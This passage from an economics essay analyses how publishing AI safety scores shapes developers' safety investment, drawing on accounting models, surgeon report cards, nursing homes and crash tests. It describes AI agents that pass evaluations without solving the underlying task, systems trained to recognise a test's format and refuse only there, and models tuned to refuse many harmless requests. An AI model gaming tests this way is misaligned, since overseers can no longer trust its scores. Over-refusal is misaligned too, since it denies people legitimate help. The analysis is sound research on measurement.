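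The best-known result on precision, from Kanodia, Singh and Spero's *Imprecision in Accounting Measurement* (2005), is that some error in measuring a company's investment can raise the company's value. Jiang gives a simplified version. A manager knows how profitable a project is (*θ*) and chooses how much to invest (*k*). The project earns *θk − k²/2* now and *γθk* later, but the current owners sell the company before the later profit arrives, so in its place they receive what buyers expect it to be. The efficient investment is *(1 + γ)θ*.

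Take *θ* = 10 and *γ* = 0.5, so that the efficient investment is 15. There are two ways to go wrong:

- Buyers know how profitable the project is, but see only a noisy report of the investment. They can work out what the manager will choose, and they put any difference in the report down to measurement error. Extra investment then earns the owners nothing from buyers, so the manager considers only the current profit and invests 10.
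- Buyers see the exact investment but do not know how profitable the project is. They take a large investment as a sign of a good project, so managers invest more to look better. Buyers allow for this, as they do in Stein's model, and investment still settles at *(1 + 2γ)θ* = 20.

In this example, the project is worth 112.5 if the manager invests 15 and 100 if the manager invests either 10 or 20, so both errors reduce its value equally. When buyers do not know the profitability, some noise in the report weakens the link between investment and price and brings investment down from 20 towards 15. With too much noise, investment falls below 15.

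In a different version, the report is usually exact but occasionally worthless. A small enough chance of a worthless report always makes investment more efficient, according to slides by Kurt Gee that summarize the result (Gee, in *Imprecision in Accounting Measurement*).

In the accounting model, better projects attract more investment, so buyers can learn something about a project from how much is invested in it, whereas in the safety model every developer makes the same effort, so outsiders learn nothing from it. In both models, though, the best level of noise is higher when outsiders know less. Kanodia and colleagues found that more imprecision is worth tolerating when managers have a larger information advantage over investors. In the safety model, the best noise variance is four times the variance of safety, so if the variance of safety doubled, the best noise variance would double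 too, from 16 to 32.

Liang (2019), in *How Much Value Does Accounting Imprecision Enhance?*, fitted the accounting model to data on companies' share returns, earnings and investment. Liang estimated that existing measurement error reduced overinvestment by 28.6% in capital spending and 4.9% in research and development, though companies still overinvested on average. Making the reports 6% less precise for capital spending and 20% less precise for research would bring investment to the efficient level and raise company value by 4.2% and 22%, respectively. The study estimates the size of these effects if managers behave as the model describes, but does not test whether they do.

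In other models, more precision helps. *Dynamic effects of information disclosure on investment efficiency*, by Dutta and Nezlobin, studies a company that invests repeatedly. In their model, more precise information about the company's future stock of capital always helps, because it weakens the owners' incentive to underinvest. Information about future earnings has a different effect. Chicago Booth's *The Observer Effect in Accounting* reports a similar split in Kanodia and Sapra's own model, where investors' inferences from earnings tend to improve investment and their inferences from cash flow tend to harm it, so measuring investment more accurately is likely to help.

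Imprecise reporting is harmful too. *Information versus Investment* (2017), by Terry, Whited and Zakolyukina, estimates a model in which less informative earnings raise the cost of capital and reduce average company value by 5.7%. Eliminating misreporting entirely leads managers to distort their real investments instead, but the best level of disclosure regulation in the model is still stricter than the estimated level.

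Precise safety tests help if developers would otherwise do too little of the measured work, but not if they would do too much. There is a strong argument that AI developers would do too little, so it would be a mistake to conclude that safety tests should be vague.

### The objection that markets provide too little safety

A model's harms often fall on third parties, so a company that makes its model safer pays the whole cost and receives only part of the benefit. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that private companies also have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. A developer that delays a release for more testing also risks losing customers to less careful competitors.

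In the model, this objection changes only the value to society of a unit of effort. If that value is 1.0 instead of 0.2, the efficient effort is 1.0. The developer's effort of 0.8 under the precise figure is then too low, but the loss is only 0.02. With the noisy figure, effort falls to 0.25 and the loss is 0.28, and with no figure the loss is 0.5. Precision now helps, and an outsider should be glad to see developers working hard on their scores. Judged only by effort, the precise and noisy figures are equally good when a unit is worth 0.525.

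The benefit could plausibly be large. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, points out that the United States effectively gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. Many experts think the catastrophic risks from AI over the next decade are at least that large. American policymakers value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head.

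But the benefit of effort on the *figure* equals the real safety it creates multiplied by the value of that safety. If a unit of effort creates 0.2 units of safety worth 1 each, the benefit is 0.2. If the same safety is worth 5 each, the benefit is 1.0, and the objection succeeds. Arguments like Jones's concern only the value of safety. If the effort creates no safety, because the model has only learned to recognize the test, it is wasted however valuable safety is. The objection therefore depends mainly on how much safer a model becomes in use when its developer works to improve the score, which has to be measured for each test.

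The objection also applies to the reward, which the model sets at one unit paid by outsiders for each unit of estimated safety. They may pay less when the harm falls on strangers. If buyers pay only 0.3 per unit, effort under the precise test is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24.

### Models of AI safety investment from 2026

In 2026, economists published several models of whether markets produce too much or too little AI safety. None of the three below includes a published safety figure, so they are relevant to how valuable more safety work would be, but not to how strongly outsiders react to scores.

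*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) considers one company that provides a model to several competing businesses, which build it into their products. In its example, the businesses are travel agencies with a customer-service chatbot that might give unqualified legal advice. Accidents lose the agencies money and damage their reputations, and both the agencies and the provider can pay for extra safety training. Each addition to the training data reduces accidents by less than the one before. The provider earns fees that it negotiates separately with each agency.

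The agencies tend to invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's total profit. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals, and it ignores their losses when deciding how much to invest. If enough agencies sell similar enough services, they also invest more than would maximize the sum of profits and consumers' gains from trade. In Tsoy's formula, this takes three agencies when their services are close substitutes (0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1) and eight at 0.5.

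The provider may invest too little because, when it bargains with its customers, it captures only part of what its safety work is worth to them. Suppose it charges a subscription and has half the bargaining power, and its general training data loses value quickly when the agencies apply its AI model to their own tasks (an exponent of 0.5 in the economic model). It then trains on about a quarter as much safety data as the industry would want. As long as the agencies still do some training of their own, they make up the shortfall, so the final products are no less safe. But the industry pays more, because each agency repeats work the provider could have done once for all of them.

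Tsoy assumes that all the businesses are alike, that AI does not drive any of them out of the market, and that accidents are minor enough to follow smooth statistical laws, which excludes catastrophic risk. The model's main measure of welfare also leaves out the direct harm that accidents do to consumers. "Too much safety" therefore means more than is best financially for the businesses and their customers. The provider's underinvestment matters more for published figures because model developers publish most of them.

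Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study the catastrophic risks that Tsoy leaves out. In their model, companies compete to be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental work. Each company divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of winning, and safety, which makes a disaster less likely. They assume that winning is enormously valuable and that an unsafe winner could cause a catastrophe for everyone.

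As more companies join the race, each puts a larger share of its resources into speed, and the risk of disaster rises. Beyond a certain number, companies keep racing even though building AGI has a negative expected value for the one that builds it. As Dziuda explained to the University of Chicago's policy school (UChicago Harris (2026)), a company that drops out still suffers if a rival causes a catastrophe, so it may as well try to win. Giving companies more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it can also make the race safer when the number of companies is below that cut-off.

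This model supports the underprovision objection most strongly, because companies in it spend too little on safety even though they would suffer from the disaster themselves. It also contains a trap similar to Stein's, in which all the companies might prefer a slower race but none gains by slowing down alone. In the model, a credible commitment to safer development can help, because rivals respond by slowing down too. A safety score would change the result only if it measured the risk of catastrophe and not just everyday misbehaviour, and if customers or regulators rewarded a good score enough to offset the advantage of being first.

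Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, studies businesses that use AI agents, programs that carry out work on their own. An agent may divert some of its computing capacity from useful work to merely appearing successful, such as by passing an evaluation without solving the underlying problem. Diverting more capacity makes a loss that hits every business more likely. Each business treats that shared risk as fixed and ignores its own contribution to it, so businesses may install too much AI capacity, although in an example with two industries one of them installs too little.

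In one version of the model, owners can pay to verify what their agents do. When all of them verify more, their agents do more useful work, which raises demand for workers and therefore wages. Higher wages make useful AI work less profitable, which offsets part of the gain. More verification therefore does not always make people better off, but a small, coordinated shift of spending from AI capacity to verification can, because it reduces diversion and the shared risk without reducing useful output. Pinter took plausible parameter values from AI models rather than data, and at the AI models' central estimates the shared risk currently adds little to diversion.

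## What developers neglect when only part of safety is measured

Signal jamming explains why a developer may spend too much on its published figure, but a developer can also spend the right total on the wrong mix of work. Suppose it employs the right number of safety researchers, 100. Ninety-five train the model to refuse harmful chat requests, because the company publishes its refusal score. The other five study whether the model damages files or hides its mistakes when it works alone for hours. Cutting the safety budget would not correct this imbalance, and extra money might also go mostly to refusal training.

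### The multitasking problem

Economists call this distortion the *multitasking problem*, in which rewarding the measured part of a job draws effort away from the unmeasured part. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) sets out the theory, with teachers as one example. A school can test pupils' basic skills, but it can hardly measure whether they become curious. If it pays teachers by test results, they move hours from encouraging curiosity to test practice until an extra hour of either is worth the same to them.

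The school cannot offer a matching bonus for curiosity because it cannot measure curiosity, so it can protect the unmeasured work only by paying less for the measured work. Holmström and Milgrom use this reasoning to explain why some jobs pay fixed wages even though employers have good measures of output and workers respond strongly to bonuses. The argument assumes that teachers on a fixed wage would do a decent job of both tasks, and that the tasks compete for the same hours. If test practice also made pupils more curious, the bonus would help with both.

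Nobody can end the reward for a published safety figure the way a school can stop paying for test results, because the reward comes from many customers and investors who each use the best information they have.

### Hard and soft information

*The Real Costs of Financial Efficiency When Some Information Is Soft* (Edmans, Heinle and Huang, 2016) applies similar reasoning to what companies publish. *Hard* information is quantitative and outsiders can verify it, as with quarterly earnings. *Soft* information is information they cannot verify, such as the skill of a company's staff. In AI, a harmful-answer rate is fairly hard because an outside tester can rerun the same prompts, while how seriously a developer investigates strange behaviour in its models is soft.

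In their model, a company is good or bad with equal probability, and only insiders know which. A bad company always has low earnings this year. A good company can invest in something intangible, such as training its staff, which raises its long-run value but makes low earnings more likely this year. The chance of low earnings is 25% if it invests half of its new money this way and 100% if it invests all of it.

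Suppose investors expect good companies to invest half. When they see low earnings, they lower their estimate of the chance that the company is good from 50% to 20%, because bad companies report low earnings four times as often. A manager who cares about the share price therefore invests too little. More precise earnings reports make this penalty for investing more frequent, so the manager invests even less.

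If the company could also prove its long-run value, it would do best to publish everything. Because it cannot, its managers invest efficiently only when it keeps its earnings vague too. But investors who know little demand better terms when they supply money. Edmans and colleagues conclude that companies should report precisely if their investment opportunities are poor, or so good that managers will take them anyway, and that companies in between should report less.

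Those companies may be unable to keep that policy. A manager who invests and still gets high earnings will want to publish them, so investors will treat a vague report as a sign of low earnings. Some companies have nonetheless refused to publish. When Google first sold shares, it announced that it would not give earnings guidance, and in 2001 Porsche lost its place in a German share index because it would not report quarterly.

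Uneven measurement can also lead organizations to measure less. *Unbalanced Information* (Einhorn and Ziv, 2007) models a manager who divides a fixed resource between two divisions and can then pay for a performance measure that reflects one division better than the other. A manager who expects to publish the measure gives the better-measured division too much. Investors therefore infer from a published result that the manager has allocated resources badly. As a result, managers publish less often, and sometimes don't buy a measure that would have been worth its price for internal use alone. By the same logic, an AI developer might skip a test that its own engineers would find useful.

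### Ten researchers and two kinds of safety

A small example with invented numbers shows how far the mix can shift. A developer has ten safety researchers and cannot hire more. Of these, *x* work on harmful chat requests, which a published test measures, and *y* work on failures in long unsupervised tasks, which no published test measures. Both kinds of work matter equally, and both have diminishing returns:

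*underlying safety = √x + √y, where x + y = 10*

The best split is five and five, which gives 4.47. Without a published figure, the developer gains 0.2 from each unit of either kind of safety, perhaps because it avoids lawsuits. It therefore chooses the even split. Publishing the chat score adds the reaction strength *b* to the reward for that kind only, so the developer now maximizes

*(0.2 + b)√x + 0.2√y*

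It does so when *x/y = ((0.2 + b)/0.2)²*. The table uses the reaction strengths from the earlier model with one kind of effort.

| Reaction strength | Researchers on measured work | Researchers on unmeasured work | Measured safety | Unmeasured safety | Underlying safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no figure) | 5.0 | 5.0 | 2.24 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| 0.25 (noisy test) | 8.4 | 1.6 | 2.89 | 1.28 | 4.17 |
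| 0.8 (precise test) | 9.6 | 0.4 | 3.10 | 0.62 | 3.72 |

With the precise test, measured safety is 39% higher than with no published figure, but underlying safety is 17% lower. The developer has not manipulated anything, because its model does refuse more harmful requests.

The budget is fixed here, so the whole loss comes from how the developer splits its researchers. With the same lopsided split, it would need 14.4 researchers to get back to 4.47. If publishing the figure led it to hire 15, the public would be slightly better off despite the bad split. The result also depends on how the developer split its researchers before publication. One that had been neglecting chat requests might move closer to the right split once it had to publish a score for them.

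### Surgeons' report cards

In December 1990, New York State began publishing each hospital's death rate after coronary bypass surgery, an operation that routes blood around a blocked heart artery. From 1992 it also published rates for individual surgeons, and Pennsylvania introduced similar report cards in November 1992. Both states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but surgeons could see signs of illness that the state databases did not record. The rates also covered only patients who had the operation, so if a surgeon turned away a very ill patient who then died, the death did not count toward that surgeon's rate.

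New York's published adjusted death rate fell from 4.17% in 1989 to 2.45% in 1992, according to *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery*, a review of the evidence by Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues (2026).

*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2002) looked at everyone who might have needed the operation, using US Medicare insurance records on elderly patients admitted to hospital with a heart attack between 1987 and 1994. Hospitals have little choice about which of these patients they admit, because a heart attack is an emergency. The study compared changes in New York and Pennsylvania with changes in other states, and used each patient's hospital costs in the previous year to measure how ill the patient already was.

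Between 1990 and 1994, the previous-year costs of bypass patients fell by 7% in the two report-card states and hardly changed elsewhere. Among all heart-attack patients, those costs rose by 8.5% in the two states and 9.4% elsewhere, so surgeons were choosing healthier patients from a pool that had not become healthier. The share of heart-attack patients who had a bypass within a year rose by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points, from about 13%, and the entire increase came from people who had not been in hospital the year before.

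Those healthier patients gained no measurable health benefit from the extra operations. Patients who had been in hospital the year before did worse, with readmissions for heart failure rising by about 2.3 percentage points, on a base of 9.4%, and repeat heart attacks by about 0.5 points, on a base of 5.5%. By one estimate, there were also 0.8 more deaths per hundred of these patients, though by another there was no significant increase. When Dranove and colleagues counted only bypass patients, as earlier studies had, the death rate appeared to fall by about one percentage point.

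Surveys of surgeons gave similar results. In one that Dranove and colleagues cite, 63% of heart surgeons said they accepted only healthier bypass candidates because of the report cards. In another, which Leivaditis and colleagues describe, 66% of New York heart surgeons said they would be less likely to operate on a high-risk bypass patient than on an equally risky patient with a torn aorta. New York did not publish death rates for the aorta operation.

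Turning patients away is manipulation because it lowers a surgeon's death rate without improving the surgery. The people neglected were those not counted in the published rate.

The report cards also did some good, as sicker heart-attack patients more often went to teaching hospitals, and the researchers treated teaching status as a rough sign of quality. The data cover at most four years after publication began, and Dranove and colleagues caution that report cards could work better over a longer period or with a different design. The cause is also less certain because, when they allowed the two states to have their own trends over time, the changes in treatment disappeared, though the worse health outcomes remained. They attribute this to the difficulty of distinguishing a steady trend from the effect of a reform in so short a period. They suggest reporting on everyone with an illness instead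 of everyone who has an operation, so that surgeons would gain less by refusing patients.

### Nursing homes

The American agency that runs Medicare began publishing quality measures for nursing homes in six pilot states in April 2002, and then nationwide. One measure was the share of residents who needed help with daily activities. Government inspectors were already checking each home on about 190 aspects of quality, so researchers could see what happened to the aspects the new measures left out.

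Lu (2012), in *Multitasking, Information Disclosure, and Product Quality*, found that nursing homes improved on the reported aspects of quality and got worse on the unreported ones. The study found no sign that homes had cut the resources they devoted to quality. The ten-researcher example has the same pattern, in which the budget stays the same and the mix changes. Consumers had also begun to respond to the published measures, which gave homes a reason to shift effort.

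A companion paper, Lu's *How Do Nonprofits Respond to Quality Disclosure?*, covers 5,434 nursing homes inspected between January and September 2002, including 1,035 non-profit ones. Inspections came at random times, so some homes in the pilot states were inspected before the policy began and others after. Lu compared the change in those states with the change in states where the policy had not yet started, and compared reported with unreported aspects of quality. Non-profit homes shifted effort as much as commercial ones did, and those that relied more on donations were more likely to do worse on the unreported aspects.

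Lu warns against concluding that care got worse overall. If the published measures are the ones that matter most to residents' health, the shift may have been a sensible use of limited resources.

Neglect can also begin after measurement ends. *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality*, a working paper on nursing-home inspections, finds that homes improve strongly in several core areas for an inspection, then lose nearly all of the improvement as soon as the inspection ends. The inspection ratings still predict which homes are better. The same pattern could occur when an AI developer tests a model thoroughly before release and then updates it for months.

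### Crash tests on one side of the car

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, introduced a difficult crash test in 2012. Only a quarter of the car's width hits a barrier at 40 miles per hour, which mimics clipping a tree or another car. The barrier was always on the driver's side, because every car has a driver but may not have a passenger. Over the next few years, thirteen manufacturers changed the structure of 97 models, and nearly three-quarters of those models earned the top rating, "good".

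IIHS then tested the passenger sides of seven small SUVs that were all rated good on the driver's side, and reported the results in *Small overlap gap* (2016). Only the Hyundai Tucson performed at the level of a good rating. Three were acceptable, two marginal, and the Toyota RAV4 was poor. The barrier pushed up to 13 inches further into the RAV4's cabin on the passenger's side than on the driver's. The Subaru Forester and Mazda CX-5 looked the same on both sides with the bumper covers off, but their passenger sides held up much worse.

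IIHS also ran an older, easier test, in which 40% of the car's width hits the barrier, on the passenger side of the RAV4 and the Honda CR-V. Both did well. Countries where people drive on the left run this test on the right-hand side, so a manufacturer that sells the same design worldwide has to strengthen both sides. Only IIHS ran the narrower test. The comparison covers only two cars, but it suggests that manufacturers strengthened the sides that were tested.

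The sample is small, and cars are a little asymmetrical because the steering wheel and pedals need extra bracing. IIHS had also encouraged manufacturers to fix the driver's side first if that was quicker. Manufacturers improved the driver's side more than the passenger side, but nothing in these tests suggests that passengers became less safe than before. This is milder neglect than the decline in the nursing homes.

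Manufacturers seem to have responded after IIHS said that it might rate the passenger side. IIHS's *Ten out of 13 midsize cars earn good ratings* (2017) reported that none of the cars in the first official round had a poor or marginal passenger-side structure. These cars were a different class of vehicle from the SUVs, so comparing the two rounds does not measure the improvement exactly. In the next round, five of seven small SUVs were rated good, one marginal and one poor, according to AutoGuide's *IIHS Evaluates Seven Small SUVs in New Crash Test* (2018). The poor one was the Ford Escape. The Truth About Cars' *Latest IIHS Crash Tests* (2018) reported that Ford had reinforced the Escape's driver's side for the 2017 model year but not its passenger's side.

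### Safety scores that rise with general ability

Some AI safety tests largely measure how capable a model is. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues combined models' results on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single capability score, then checked how closely a range of safety tests followed that score across dozens of models. Many of the safety tests followed it closely, and also tracked the amount of computing used in training. A developer could raise its score on such a test by training a bigger model, which it meant to do anyway, and present the result as progress on safety, a practice Ren and colleagues called safetywashing.

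The models in that study are old, but the same thing can happen wherever a safety test rewards knowledge. A question about a medical myth, for example, tests what a model knows as well as whether it is honest. MASK, the source of xAI's dishonesty rates, measures the two separately by judging honesty against the model's own beliefs and accuracy against the facts. Ren and other researchers introduced it in 2025 and found that larger models were more accurate but no more honest.

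A safety score that correlates strongly with capability can still be useful. A model that knows more medicine will give fewer dangerous answers by mistake. Companies with the biggest models may also do the most safety training, so capability and safety scores could rise together even if neither caused the other. Comparing models of similar capability that received different amounts of safety training would help separate these explanations. But if capability does drive a score, a developer that makes its model more capable gets the reward for a better score without doing any extra safety work.

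### Refusing harmless requests

Developers can lower a harmful-answer rate by making the model refuse more requests of every kind, including legitimate ones such as a nurse's question about lethal doses or a novelist's question about poisons. A chatbot often cannot tell these people from someone with bad intentions.

Suppose a model gives each request a suspicion score and refuses any request above a cut-off. Scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, averaging 0 for harmless requests and 4 for harmful ones. With the cut-off at 2, the model answers 2.3% of harmful requests and refuses 2.3% of harmless ones. If the developer lowers the cut-off to 1, the model answers only about 0.1% of harmful requests but refuses 16% of harmless ones.

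If one request in a thousand is harmful, for every million requests the lower cut-off prevents about 21 harmful answers and blocks about 136,000 harmless ones. That could be worth it for questions about biological weapons, but hardly for questions about picking locks.

The developer could instead train the model to better distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. If harmful requests then scored 5 on average, the original cut-off of 2 would also give a harmful-answer rate of about 0.1%, while the model would still refuse only 2.3% of harmless requests. Moving the cut-off is much less work, and an outsider who sees only the harmful-answer rate cannot tell which approach the developer took.

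Also publishing the refusal rate for harmless requests, as Anthropic does in its system card, removes most of this advantage. Developers have a commercial reason to limit these refusals too, because customers notice them. Refusing too much is therefore probably less of a danger than neglecting failures that customers rarely see.

### Results before and after safeguards

A model can score well on a harmful-answer test because it lacks dangerous knowledge or because safeguards, such as refusal training and answer filters, stop it from sharing what it knows. Testing the model with and without safeguards shows which explanation applies, as Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*. They found that leading companies rarely ran both tests, that their methods differed, and that they often reported results too vaguely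 to guide policy. For Llama 3.1, for example, Meta said only that it had not detected a meaningful increase in what malicious users could do.

*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025) illustrated the point with four models that are now out of date. It estimated their dangerous knowledge using multiple-choice chemistry questions innocuous enough not to trigger refusals. It then measured how often each model complied when the questions were rewritten as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make.

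| Model | Correct answers on chemistry questions | Compliance with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o1 | 70–75% | Below 15% |
| OpenAI's GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% |
| Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% |

If only compliance with dangerous requests is measured, o1 looks about as safe as Gemini 1.5 Pro. But o1 knew far more chemistry, so it would be more useful to someone who jailbroke it, retrained it to stop refusing, or stole it. GPT-4o and o1 look the same on chemistry knowledge, although GPT-4o complied with at least three times as many dangerous requests. Bowen and colleagues present the exercise as a demonstration of the method, because they had no access to versions without safeguards and the chemistry questions are only a stand-in for a proper test.

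Which results a developer publishes also affects where it puts its effort. If it publishes only results with safeguards, it gains as much from an effective filter as from leaving dangerous material out of the training data. The filter is probably easier to build, but it doesn't help once someone has stolen the model, and protecting the model against theft doesn't improve the published results. A developer that published only results *without* safeguards would not improve them by making the safeguards work.

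Publishing everything could help attackers, who can use a detailed report on what an unprotected model can do to decide which models are worth stealing. Bowen and colleagues therefore recommend requiring companies to give both sets of results to approved government bodies, and setting minimum standards for what the public sees.

### When measured and unmeasured safety improve together

The strongest reply to the multitasking argument is that work on one part of safety may also improve others. A team that teaches a model to recognize harmful intent in chat may also make it more careful during long tasks. In the crash tests, three of the seven SUVs held up about equally well on both sides, which fits this reply.

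The ten-researcher example can include such a benefit. Let *s* be the fraction of measured work that also counts towards the unmeasured kind:

*underlying safety = √x + √(y + sx)*

At *s* = 0, publishing a precise figure lowers underlying safety by 0.75 units, as before. At *s* = 0.2, the developer puts all ten researchers on measured work, but the loss is only 0.17. Once *s* reaches about 0.38, there is no loss, because putting everyone on measured work is also best for the public.

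The size of *s* probably varies by test. It may be large between refusing one kind of harmful chat request and refusing another, and close to zero between refusing harmful chat requests and protecting the model from theft. Readers can't infer it from the published scores, because those rise whether *s* is large or small.

Surprise tests could show whether developers' work on measured behaviours also improves unmeasured ones. An outside group could choose a behaviour that no developer publishes figures on, then compare models that have good published safety scores with models of similar general ability that have worse ones. If the models with better published scores also do better on the surprise test, the measured work is probably carrying over. If they do no better, or do worse, it is not. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety ran a simpler version of this test when it first crashed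 cars on the passenger's side.

Trends over time would be harder to interpret. If the unmeasured behaviour gets worse after developers start publishing figures on something else, that points to neglect, as in the nursing homes. If it stays level, it might have improved without publication, so researchers would need to compare it with the trend at developers that had not yet started publishing. Lu's study covered thousands of nursing homes and a policy that began on different dates in different states. There are perhaps a dozen large AI developers, and each new model changes many things at once, so even a large effect could go undetected.

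Records of how developers divide staff and computing time would show whether researchers had moved to the measured work, but not whether the move made the model less safe. Finding that out would require sampling ordinary use, including requests the model refused, much as Dranove and colleagues followed all heart-attack patients instead of only those who had surgery.

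## How manipulation changes the incentive to invest

The developers in the previous two sections earned their scores by making their AI systems safer in some way, even if the gain was small or took resources from other work. Developers can also raise a score without making the system safer. If this is cheap enough, it changes how much they spend on real safety work.

### What counts as manipulation

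Suppose an AI system answers 10% of the harmful requests in a published test, and its developer wants to report 5%. The developer could lower the reported figure in four ways.

| What the developer does | Effect on ordinary use |
|---|---|
| Real improvement: it trains the system to recognize harmful intent in general | Harmful answers fall by about half |
| Narrow improvement: it trains the system to refuse the kinds of request the test covers | Harmful answers halve for those kinds of request only |
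| Manipulation: it trains the system to recognize the test's format and refuse whatever arrives in it | None |
| Lying: it gets 10% on the test and publishes 5% | None |

Manipulation, like lying about a test result, raises the published figure without improving safety. An auditor who reruns the test will catch a lie but will get a manipulated figure again, because it is the test's true result. Only a test that the developer has not seen can reveal manipulation.

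A harder case is training on prompts that resemble the test. In *Leaderboard Incentives*, Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026) distinguish training on the test *set*, meaning the actual questions, from training on the test *task*, meaning material that matches the test's format or scoring rules. Training on the task is hard to detect, and benchmark rules often do not forbid it. Chen and colleagues say it is not necessarily a sign of cheating.

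Suppose the developer writes 5,000 requests in the style of the published ones and trains its system to refuse them, and its test result falls from 10% to 5%. Whether this is improvement or manipulation depends on how the system then handles the same kinds of requests from real users, in their own words. If it answers half as many of those as before, the developer has made a narrow improvement. If it still answers 10% of them, the developer has manipulated the figure. If it answers 9%, the training was mostly manipulation, so the difference between the two is a matter of degree.

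Nobody can settle this by reading the training data, because the same data could produce any of these outcomes. Rules therefore have to ban particular acts, such as training on the test prompts, so they will miss some manipulation and forbid some useful training.

The definition also ignores intent. *GAPERON* (Godey, Antoun and colleagues, 2025), a report on a family of French-English language models, tested the filters developers use to select training text from the web by hiding 35 questions from well-known capability tests among about 100,000 web documents. One filter ranked all 25 questions from two of those tests in the top 5%. A developer that kept only that top 5% would make leaked questions like these about twenty times as common in its training data, even if nobody intended it. The resulting test score would mislead a buyer as much as deliberate manipulation would, although a regulator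 considering a fine would probably care about the difference.

### Adding manipulation to the example

The earlier numerical example of a safety figure needs one more term:

*published figure = underlying safety + e + m + noise*

As before, *e* is effort that does a little good, worth 0.2 to society per unit. The new term *m* is the number of points that manipulation adds. Manipulation does no good and costs the developer *m²/(2g)*, where *g* is how easy manipulation is. When *g* is 4, adding one point costs 0.125 and adding two costs 0.5.

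Another small amount of manipulation costs *m/g* per point and earns the reaction strength *b*. The developer therefore continues until the two are equal:

*m = b × g*

If *g* is 4 for every developer, each adds the same 3.2 points to its figure. The differences between developers stay the same, so outsiders learn as much from the figure as before. They subtract the 3.2 along with the expected effort and still estimate safety correctly on average. The reaction strength and effort both stay at 0.8.

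But each developer now spends 1.28 on manipulation, about seven times the 0.18 that society loses to overinvestment. This is signal jamming again, because a developer that stopped manipulating while the others continued would save 1.28 but lose 2.56 in reputation.

Developers are unlikely to be so similar, because they differ in their scruples, how much they know about a test, and how easily others could catch them. Suppose *g* is 2 for three-quarters of developers and 10 for the rest, so its mean is 4 and its variance is 12. Outsiders know these proportions but cannot tell which developers are which, and *g* is unrelated to how safe a developer's system is.

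A high figure can now come from safety, luck or an unusual talent for manipulation. Because *m* is *b* times *g*, manipulation adds *12b²* to the variance of the figure. Outsiders again credit the share of the variance that comes from safety:

*b = 4 / (4 + 1 + 12b²)*, or *b(5 + 12b²) = 4*

The reaction strength appears on both sides because a weaker reaction makes manipulation less rewarding, and less manipulation makes the figure more trustworthy. The two effects balance at *b* = 0.5, since 0.5 × (5 + 3) = 4.

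Effort falls to 0.5 with it. The table compares the three cases. Uncertainty is again the variance that remains in outsiders' estimates of safety.

| | Reaction strength and effort | Loss from overinvestment | Average cost of manipulation | Total waste | Remaining uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No manipulation possible | 0.80 | 0.180 | 0 | 0.180 | 0.8 |
| *g* is 4 for everyone | 0.80 | 0.180 | 1.280 | 1.460 | 0.8 |
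| *g* is 2 or 10, unseen | 0.50 | 0.045 | 0.500 | 0.545 | 2.0 |

Compared with a figure that nobody can manipulate, the manipulable figure in the last row cuts the loss from overinvestment by three-quarters but triples the total waste. Outsiders trust the figure less, so they pay less for every point, including points earned through real work. Measuring only overinvestment would therefore make manipulation look like an improvement.

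Total waste does not always rise. With *b* at 0.5, it exceeds the original 0.18 only if the average *g* is above about 1.1. If about one developer in fifty found manipulation extremely easy (*g* around 24.5) and the others could not manipulate at all, the variance of *g* would still be about 12 and outsiders would lose as much information as in the last row, but total waste would be only about 0.11.

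The averages also hide differences between developers. Suppose two developers have equally safe systems, both at the average of 10, but one has a *g* of 2 and adds one point by manipulation, while the other has a *g* of 10 and adds five. Outsiders subtract the average manipulation of two points from both figures and move the results halfway toward 10, so they estimate the developers' safety at 9.5 and 11.5. To match the other's published figure, the developer with the lower *g* would need a system four points safer, a difference of two standard deviations. Customers who choose by the figure will therefore often choose the developer that manipulates more.

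The fall in effort benefits society only if developers were doing too much of the measured work. If markets provide too little safety, and a unit of effort is worth 1.0 to society instead of 0.2, then cutting effort from 0.8 to 0.5 raises society's loss from 0.02 to 0.125. Society also bears the 0.5 spent on manipulation.

### Reporting bias in accounting

Accounting researchers study the same problem in company reports, where they call manipulation *bias*. Fischer and Verrecchia published a model of it in 2000, and *Bias and the Commitment to Disclosure* (Heinle and Verrecchia, 2016) restates and extends that model.

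In the original, a firm privately observes its earnings and can publish a different number. It chooses the bias *B* to maximize

*xP − cB²/2*

where *P* is its share price, *c* is how costly bias is, and *x* is how much the firm currently wants a high price. Investors do not know *x*. The firm's best choice is a bias of *βx/c*, where *β* is how strongly the price responds to the report, so *x/c* does the same job as *g* above. The price response satisfies

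*β = σ² / (σ² + η + β²θ/c²)*

where *σ²* is the variance of the firm's value, *η* is the noise in its earnings, and *θ* is the variance of *x*. With *σ²* at 4, *η* at 1 and *θ/c²* at 12, this is the equation for the safety figure, and *β* is 0.5. If investors know the firm's motive exactly, *θ* is zero and the price responds as it would to honest reports, although the firm still pays to bias them.

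Fischer and Verrecchia modeled a single firm. Heinle and Verrecchia extended the model to several firms with related earnings, each of which decides whether to commit to publishing before it knows its own earnings. When more firms publish, investors rely less on any one report, so each firm gains less from biasing its own and does so less. In the safety example, if ten developers published and their safety levels had a correlation of 0.5, outsiders' reaction to a developer's own figure would fall from 0.5 to 0.43, and the average cost of manipulation would fall from 0.50 to 0.37.

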